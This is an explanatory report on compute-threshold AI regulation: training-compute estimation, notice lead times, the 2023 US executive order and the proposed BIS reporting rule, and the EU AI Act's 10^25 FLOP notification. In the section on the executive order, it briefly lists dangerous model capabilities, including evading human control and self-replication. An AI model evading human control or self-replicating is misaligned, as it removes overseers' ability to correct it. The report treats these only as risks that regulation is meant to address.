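# Compute-based rules that act before an AI model is trained

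## How a rule can act before a model exists

Compute-based rules attach a legal duty to the amount of computation that a developer uses, or plans to use, to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer knows this amount, at least roughly, before training starts. If a law requires developers to report it then, a government can learn of a powerful model before the model exists.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step inside a chip. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The main thresholds in the 2023 US executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's legislation are 10^25 (ten million billion billion) or 10^26 FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP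 per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

### From plan to release

Developers build a large model in stages, and lawmakers can tie a duty to any stage. The event that sets off the duty is called its trigger.

Before the main training begins, the developer chooses a design, decides how many parameters the model will have (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and how much data it will learn from, runs small experiments, and reserves chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the data, staff and computing power for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers who spend that much want to forecast the result. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company used the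 planned compute to predict its model's performance on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, before the main training began. A duty could start when the developer settles the plan or books the chips, but the authority would then receive a description of a model that nobody can yet test.

Pre-training comes next, and is the first and usually largest stage of training. The model processes a broad body of text and other data, divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts what comes next. After each batch, software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months. A rule can be triggered on the day the run starts or on the day the total compute used so far passes a threshold.

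In post-training, the developer shapes or extends what the pre-trained model can do, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This used to take little computation. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, took about 14%. If a rule counts post-training compute, a model can cross a threshold after pre-training ends.

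Evaluators test what a model can do, and "red teams" try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Developers can also test unfinished versions during training, which is useful because abilities sometimes appear that nobody forecast. But a full assessment has to wait for the finished model. A law could make a worrying test result the trigger for a duty, which would tie the duty much more closely to danger but start it much later.

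Many developers use a model internally before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, defines internal deployment as a developer making a model or system available for use inside the company, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Anthropic used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, before the model was finished. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues predict that the companies that build the most advanced future systems will use them internally before anyone else has them. First internal use is therefore another possible trigger for a rule.

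The last stage is release, when the developer may offer the model through a website or publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back.

### Lead time and response time

An earlier trigger gives more warning, but whether the warning is enough depends on two lengths of time. The lead time, L, is the time between the trigger and the moment when the capability it warns of could do harm:

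L = date of possible harm − date of the trigger

The response time, R, is how long an authority or a developer needs to put a protective measure in place. The rule helps only if L, the time between the notice and the danger, is greater than R. If a measure takes four months to prepare and the notice arrives three months before the danger, the measure will be ready a month too late.

The date when harm becomes possible depends on the kind of harm. Criminals among the public cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so that harm usually becomes possible only at release. A thief could steal the weights during training, as soon as the unfinished model is worth stealing. Mistakes or misbehaviour by a model at work inside the company become possible on the first day of internal use. For GPT-4, a duty triggered by release would have had a lead time of minus six months for harms that could come from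 internal use.

The time needed to respond varies just as much. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what different bodies could do with early notice. Government testing institutes could plan their work and keep staff free for the date when training ends. National cyber agencies could help protect the data and the computing cluster from spies and saboteurs. Police could prepare for criminal misuse, schools and universities for changes in their work, and employment services for retraining. Arranging for a team of testers to be free might take weeks, but a retraining programme could easily take years, which is probably longer than any notice given before a single training run.

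The contents of the notice also matter, because an authority loses time if it has to write back with questions. Belfield suggests that companies report the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data, the expected level of capability, the location and size of the cluster, the security measures, and the names of the evaluators and how many weeks they will have. The authority can then check these items against one another and ask for an explanation if the dates, compute and dataset size do not fit the predicted capability. Because such a notice could reveal release plans and costs to competitors and help attackers choose targets, Belfield proposes to give sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. He doubts that the paperwork would be a heavy burden, because a company preparing a frontier run already holds all this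 information.

### Two ways to estimate compute in advance

A compute-based rule can act before a model is trained only if developers can calculate the training compute in advance. The European Commission (2025) describes two common methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The first method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

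C is the training compute in FLOP, and 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter per token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. For designs that activate only part of the model for each token, the developer should count only the active parameters.

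Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can calculate this as soon as it settles the design.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak achieved in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from one another, machines fail, and the run sometimes stops to save its progress. The Commission's own example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, or close to 10^15, for Nvidia's H100 chip. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine learning infrastructure, cites Meta's utilisation figures of 38% to 43% for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100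 chips.

Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and raw utilisation figures include the repeats. *MLSYSIM* describes a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a raw utilisation of 57.8%, or 46.2% counting only the operations the model itself requires. A developer who used the raw figure to estimate compute would overstate it by a quarter. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count such repeated work.

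The Commission accepts an error margin of 30% in estimates made in advance. An error of that size doesn't affect the legal position of most models, but it can for a model near the threshold. The planned model above, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 4% under a threshold of 10^26. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be from 6.7 × 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^26. If the rule also counts post-training compute, an extra 1% would leave the model below the threshold. An extra 14% would bring the total to 1.09 × 10^26 and the duty would apply, though a developer looking only at the pre-training plan would have concluded that it did not.

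### How the size of the cluster changes the warning

The hardware formula also gives the date a run will cross a threshold. The table below assumes chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The last row uses the number of chips in Meta's Llama 3 cluster.

| Chips | FLOP per day | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 | 29 |
| 20,000 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 14 | 145 |
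| 16,384 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 18 | 177 |

With 100,000 chips, a developer passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. With 20,000 chips, reaching 10^26 takes about 145 days. A duty that starts when the developer plans the training run therefore begins earlier than one that starts when training crosses the threshold. The gap is the time from the plan to the start of training, plus the days in the table, so it depends on the cluster.

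It helps to follow one run through to the end. Suppose that a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP in pre-training and settles this plan 60 days before the start. Internal use will begin 30 days after pre-training ends, and the harm in question could occur from that day. The authority needs 90 days to prepare. (These intervals are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.)

Pre-training takes 58 days on the cluster of 100,000 chips. If notice is due when training crosses 10^26, it arrives on day 29, 59 days before internal use begins, which is too late for the authority to finish its work. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 moves the notice to day 3 and the lead time to 85 days, which is still too short. Even notice on the first day of training leaves only 88 days. Notice at the planning stage leaves 148 days, which is more than the authority needs.

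The same run takes 289 days on the cluster of 20,000 chips. A notice sent when the run crosses 10^26 would still leave the authority about 175 days, nearly twice what it needs. A rule that starts at the crossing would therefore give the authority enough time with the slower developer but not with the faster one, although both are training the same model.

The lead time also depends on how far the run's total compute exceeds the threshold. A run that goes far beyond the threshold crosses it early, with much of the training still to come, while one that ends just above it crosses on one of its last days or during post-training, which leaves hardly any lead time. Any days that a law allows for filing the report shorten the lead time further.

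A weakness of requiring notice at the planning stage is that developers may later add data, extend the training run or abandon it. The authority will receive some notices about models that are never built, and a developer that expected to stay under the threshold may exceed it. The Commission therefore expects developers whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep tracking their total compute during training.

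### Training compute as a first filter

Governments want to know whether a model will be dangerous, and training compute is only one factor in that. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, still argue that compute is the most suitable measure for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

The case for these rules begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as their training compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage because people can misuse them for worse things and more people come to rely on them. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Abilities can arrive in jumps, for example. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and that performance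 rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures would show steady progress. Either way, an official who reads "10^26 FLOP" in a notice can expect a model more capable than smaller ones of the same kind, but can't tell from the number which new abilities it will have.

Training compute is useful for early warning mainly because developers can estimate it at the planning stage, as a single number they already need for their budgets. Capabilities and user numbers are better measures of danger, but they are only available later, once there is a model to test and people are using it.

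Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies bill customers for chip-hours, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without seeing its data or the design of its model. An authority could compare the bill with the developer's report. This check is less useful when the developer trains in its own data centre, as Meta did with Llama 3, because no outside company has billing records.

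Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold also gets a weaker model. Better methods weaken this link over time, because they lower the compute needed for the same capability. The researcher Sara Hooker had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had given too little weight to the purpose of thresholds, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual.

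Their recommendation that rules count only pre-training compute has aged less well. They reasoned that fine-tuning used little computation, that developers repeat it many times, and that scaling laws described pre-training. That was a fair description in 2024, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Counting only pre-training compute now leaves out more of what makes a model capable.

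They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and say that crossing a threshold should lead to a notice to the authority, tests of the model, and an assessment of the risks. The safeguards the developer must adopt should then depend on the results. They compare this with ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out the full assessment only if it does.

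The filter will catch some large models that turn out to be harmless and miss some small ones that are dangerous. For example, the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours after researchers set it to look for poisons instead of avoiding them. Heim and Koessler would leave such specialised models largely to other laws.

A rule can require a few precautions based on the compute figure alone. The clearest case is strong security around a large training run, because protecting the weights is no use after someone has copied them. If tests later show that the model is safe enough, the developer should be free to relax the precaution.

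An authority that receives notice before training can prepare testers and require security measures straight away. Safeguards that depend on what the model can do have to wait until there is a model to test, and the weeks of testing then count towards the response time, R.

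## The 2023 US executive order and its proposed reporting rule

The US federal government began collecting companies' plans for training AI models in January 2024 under Executive Order 14110. President Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. While the order was in force, the Department of Commerce also proposed a rule that would have followed a single survey with quarterly reports.

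### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty. Companies had to report if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

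The companies had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, and about the physical and digital security of the training process. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This part of the order did not require companies to run the tests.

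Nobody can be sure before a model is built whether it will meet the definition, so the order added thresholds that a developer can check in advance. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA. The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones. A developer can cross the biological threshold with modest equipment. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier table, 1,000 chips pass it in about three days.

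Companies had to report their plans, but these thresholds applied to a model that "was trained" with more than the stated number of operations. Read literally, that describes a finished model, so a company with only a plan could have argued that it had nothing to report yet. The department's proposed rule removed this doubt by explicitly covering planned runs.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim criterion covered machines in a single data centre, joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 20,000 such chips falls far below the criterion but, at the rate in the earlier table, can still perform 10^26 operations in about five months.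 Cluster reports alone would therefore have missed some developers who could train a covered model.

### Why the order relied on the Defense Production Act

A federal agency can normally regulate companies only where Congress has authorised it, and Congress had passed no law requiring developers to report their training runs. The order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, as needed to administer the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The president had already delegated it to the Department of Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls, carries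 out such studies.

Section 705 let BIS require companies to provide information. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a company that failed to send a notification under the proposed rule could face an order to produce the information, or criminal prosecution. But this power did not let BIS approve a training run, delay it or attach safety conditions to it, so a company could have started a run the day after reporting it.

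The use of section 705 was also unusual, because requiring reports indefinitely was new. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that the government had mostly used the section for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994.

BIS had to show that national defence required the information, and it gave its reasons in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government therefore wanted to know how many US companies were building the most capable models, so that it could decide whether to stimulate their development. It wanted test results to judge whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and security details to judge whether an enemy could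 disable or manipulate them. It also wanted to prepare in case foreign adversaries or non-state groups used such models to develop weapons. This last purpose is the closest to early warning, and the timing of the report matters most for it.

### The proposed rule, step by step

BIS published the proposal on September 11, 2024, and invited comments until October 11. The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

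A company would have had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the covered activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about the training plans, security, ownership of the weights, test results and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and another seven days if BIS wanted clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

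BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but did not say whether developers should add together the compute used in these stages. If they should, post-training could push the run in the earlier example, planned at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, over the threshold. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) commented that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies need not report. BIS also did not define "plan." Developers revise their designs and budgets for months before a run, so two companies at the same stage could have disagreed about whether they had a plan to report.

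The proposal changed the criterion for computing clusters in three ways. BIS raised the threshold for networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between buildings. It also told companies to calculate the maximum speed "without sparsity". Chip makers often advertise a second, higher speed for calculations that let the chip skip many of the zeros. For the H100, this figure is about twice the ordinary one, so a company that used it would have reached 10^20 operations per second with only about 50,000 chips.

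BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with large resources, and that the training threshold was above the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The rule, which covered plans for training, was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

### How much notice the reporting dates would have given

In BIS's example, a notification due on April 15 would have to include everything planned until October 15. A run starting on October 15 would therefore be reported 183 days in advance. The longest possible notice varies by a day or two for the other reporting dates, reaching 184 days between July 15 and January 15.

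Notice of a training run planned at least six months ahead would vary from about three to six months, depending on the start date. For example, a run starting on October 16 would fall one day outside the period covered by the April report and first appear in the July report, 93 days before the start.

A company that decided on a run at short notice could start it between two reports. The table shows when BIS would first have heard of five possible runs if each company had reported on the due date.

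| Company settles the plan | Training starts | First report that lists the run | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 15 | October 15 | April 15 | 183 days before the start |
| Before April 15 | October 16 | July 15 | 93 days before the start |
| April 14 | June 13 | April 15 | 59 days before the start |
| April 16 | June 15 | July 15 | 30 days after the start |
| April 16 | April 20 | July 15 | 86 days after the start |

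The third and fourth companies both settle their plans 60 days before training, one just before the April deadline and the other two days later. BIS therefore learns of the earlier run before it starts, and of the later run a month after it starts.

This difference could determine whether an authority has time to act. In the earlier example, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes 58 days on 100,000 chips, and internal use begins 30 days later. The company that settles its plan on April 14 would begin internal use on September 9, which gives the authority a lead time of 147 days. The company that settles its plan on April 16 would begin internal use on September 11, but the authority's lead time would be only 58 days. An authority that needs 90 days to prepare would be ready in the first case and more than a month late in the second. The fifth company in the table, which starts training within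 four days, would finish pre-training on June 17, four weeks before its report was due.

If such a company owned a cluster above the criterion, BIS would already know from an earlier report that the company could pass 10^26 operations within about a month, but it would not know that the company had begun training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, pointed out the gap in its comment and warned that quarterly dates might even encourage companies to start risky runs just after reporting. It proposed that a company that unexpectedly decides on a run above the threshold should notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week. The company that settles its plan on April 16 and starts on June 15 would then report by about April 23, 53 days before training. The company that starts on April 20 would still report a few days late, but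 within the first week of the run. MIRI also suggested tying the interval between reports to the typical length of large training runs, so that reports would become more frequent if runs became shorter.

BIS would also have learned very little from the first email. The company would have given the details later, in answers to BIS's questions. It could have taken up to 30 days for the first answers, 14 for corrections and seven for clarifications, a total of 51 days even if BIS replied on the same day each time. For the run starting on June 13, the last answers could have arrived as late as June 5. This delay matters most for security, because BIS would then have had only eight days to point out a weakness before the run began.

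### Cloud providers and foreign customers

The reporting rule would not have covered a foreign company that rented US chips from abroad to train its model. For that case, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (computing power that customers rent over the internet) to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Secretary set other conditions, this meant a model that both needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster meeting the order's criterion. A run on 20,000 rented H100 chips would not have counted, however long it lasted, because the cluster would have been too small.

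This part of the order had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dates from 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024.

A transaction between a provider and its customer would trigger the reporting duty. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) gives the example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement with a US provider to train a model, which the provider would have 15 calendar days to report. The duty would also cover transactions that "could result" in the training of a large model and, as Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* adds, changes to an existing arrangement that could have this effect. According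 to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider's awareness of a high probability would count as knowledge, and the government could infer it from wilful blindness.

Because this proposal counted the 15 days from each transaction, reports would not have to wait for a quarterly date. If the parties signed 60 days before training, the report would arrive at least 45 days before the start, but if they signed ten days before, it could arrive five days after the start. The proposal's weak point is that a customer who rents a large cluster under a general contract need not explain what it is for, so the provider may recognise a training run only from the pattern of use, once the run is under way.

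The proposal also required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. That requirement came from an order issued in the last days of Trump's first term, so it did not depend on Biden's order alone. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, lists the text as a proposed rule.

### Objections in the public comments

The most basic objection to the September 2024 rule was that BIS had no authority to make it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the rule an abuse of emergency powers, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the reports would continue indefinitely. Bullock considers this a reasonable argument about policy but a weak one about law. Section 705 is worded very broadly and does not limit the government to one-off surveys, and the act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of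 critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

He also thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because it would probably have to come from a company required to report, and none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer, and OpenAI asked for standardised questions and limits on how BIS could use the answers. No court ever ruled on the matter. Some supporters of the rule evidently wanted a firmer legal basis too. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

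The industry groups focused on the workload. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 333 hours each if there are 15 companies, and about 83 hours per report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said this was too low because a company would have to involve its infrastructure, modelling, testing, business and legal teams. It described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but fewer companies would mean more hours each, and five companies sharing the 5,000 hours would each spend 1,000. Either figure is small for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

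The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA 2024) would have accepted either annual or half-yearly ones. Either schedule would have worked almost as well for surveying the industry, but annual reports would have made the rule a poor source of advance warning unless BIS also extended the six-month planning period. In an annual report due on January 15, a company would list its planned runs up to July 15. A run starting on August 1 would first appear in the following January's report, 167 days after it began, even if the company had planned it a year ahead. Half-yearly reports would still cover every run planned well in advance, but runs decided at short notice could go unreported for up to six months instead of three.

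Almost all the commenters worried about confidentiality. The reports would have described training plans, test results and the security measures around the country's most valuable models, and companies were to send their notifications by email. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password follows in another email, since anyone who breaks into the inbox can read both. BIS had promised to treat the information as confidential under section 705, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. CCIA and the Chamber also asked for an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. MIRI agreed that some of the material needed the highest level of protection, but argued that BIS should therefore store it carefully rather than collect less.

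### What companies reported before the revocation

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about it at Stanford University the same day. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quotes her as saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety results. She did not explain what the government would do with the information.

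The best evidence that companies submitted reports is a White House statement from October 2024. *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) states that developers had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The department's press release for the order's first anniversary contains the same sentence, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither statement names a company or gives a number.

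In its comment on the survey, SIIA asked BIS to let companies explain their answers about outside evaluators, to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment, and to update the list of benchmarks over time. The survey evidently covered all three subjects. If so, BIS had asked under what conditions a company would pause development or deployment, which goes beyond what section 4.2 listed.

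Bullock had predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would stay unless the next administration changed course. The new administration rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on its first day, January 20, 2025, 101 days after the comment period had closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but it did not change section 705, which only Congress can amend. When the federal government returned to the subject in June 2026, it chose voluntary access before release for models selected by capability tests, as Arnold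 & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes.

The public record does not show how many companies answered the survey, which models they described or how accurate their plans turned out to be. BIS's own estimate is little help because, eight months after the survey, it was still a range that began at zero. The published statements also do not include the date of any notification or the date when the training it described began, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government ever learned of a particular model before its developer started to train it.

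## The EU AI Act's notification at 10^25 FLOP

Since August 2, 2025, companies that plan to offer very large AI models in the European Union have had to report them to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The duty comes from the AI Act, a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, rather than from an executive order that a new president can revoke. The reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the main US threshold.

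### The presumption and the two-week limit

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video, unless its abilities turn out to be narrow. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which means a risk of widespread damage, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models.

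Article 51 places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Like the US order, the Act adds a compute threshold that a developer can check in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

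Article 52 requires a model's provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. If the provider knows in advance that a run will cross the threshold, the two weeks can begin before training starts. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

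The two weeks run from when each provider settles its plan, so a provider cannot wait for a quarterly reporting date. In the US example, the company that began training four days after settling its plan could have waited until day 86 of the run to report, but under the AI Act it would have to report by day ten.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The package did not change the threshold, the two-week limit or the Commission's powers under Articles 51 and 52. The Commission's website marks every passage that the package added or changed in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and neither article has such marks. The National Law Review also reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned.

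### When a provider knows

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the early trigger in Recital 112, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. They noted that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance, so providers can know that a model will meet the threshold before its training is complete (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

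A developer might learn only on the second-last day of a run that its model will cross the threshold, so the recital alone does not guarantee notice before training. In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run, since they plan and allocate chips before then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the two weeks begin only if the provider's continued tracking shows that the model will cross the threshold.

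The guidelines give no date for the estimate, so a developer could make it months ahead, when it settles the budget, or on the evening before the run. The Commission adds that notice may be due once a provider can "reasonably foresee" that the model is likely to meet the threshold. This favours an early date, because a company that has reserved 100,000 chips for two months can foresee the result without a formal calculation. But a company could dispute this reading, since the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

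A company could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a broad reading of that exception would cover every unfinished model. The Commission evidently reads it more narrowly, because when the duty took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks from every provider that was training, or planning to train, a model for the EU market that would exceed the threshold.

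The argument is stronger for a developer that intends to keep its model inside the company. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model built only to speed up the company's own research may fall outside the duty, even though some of the harms described earlier can begin with internal use.

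The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider calculated it. The notice leaves out most of what Belfield proposed, including the dates of the training run, so the Commission has to ask the provider when training will end before it can book testers.

### What counts towards the threshold

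The threshold applies to all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model) and fine-tuning. This is broader than Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training. The Commission decided that an exhaustive list would be impossible because methods change so quickly. It gave a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, along with examples of what does and does not count.

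| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The training of earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | The training of a parent model used in distillation |
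| | The training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Generating synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 100 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a quarter below the threshold. To produce some of the training data, the developer uses another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer must count the compute for all 10 trillion tokens, because it needed them all to find the best ones. If post-training takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the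 developer has to notify the Commission.

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer that trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a small one does not count the parent's training towards the small model's total, but does count any compute used to generate private data with the parent. The small model may therefore inherit much of the parent's ability and still stay well under 10^25 FLOP. The developer must give separate notice for the parent if it intends that model for the EU market.

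The provider should record the assumptions behind its estimate and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could actually use as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Its provider need not notify at the planning stage, so the Commission may first hear of the model during training or post-training. The Commission counts every operation equally, so using less precise arithmetic, which lets chips work faster, does not lower the count.

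### Companies that modify someone else's model

All further development by the original provider is treated as part of the same model, and its compute counts toward the same total. Under the Commission's indicative test, a different company that modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original is a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must itself notify the Commission. A company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took should use a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the cutoff for its modification. For ordinary general-purpose models, the fallback cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

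The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The limit therefore rises with the size of the original model. If a model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could use up to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider under the test. That is more than six times the 10^25 FLOP at which the company would have to report a model of its own. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as forward-looking.

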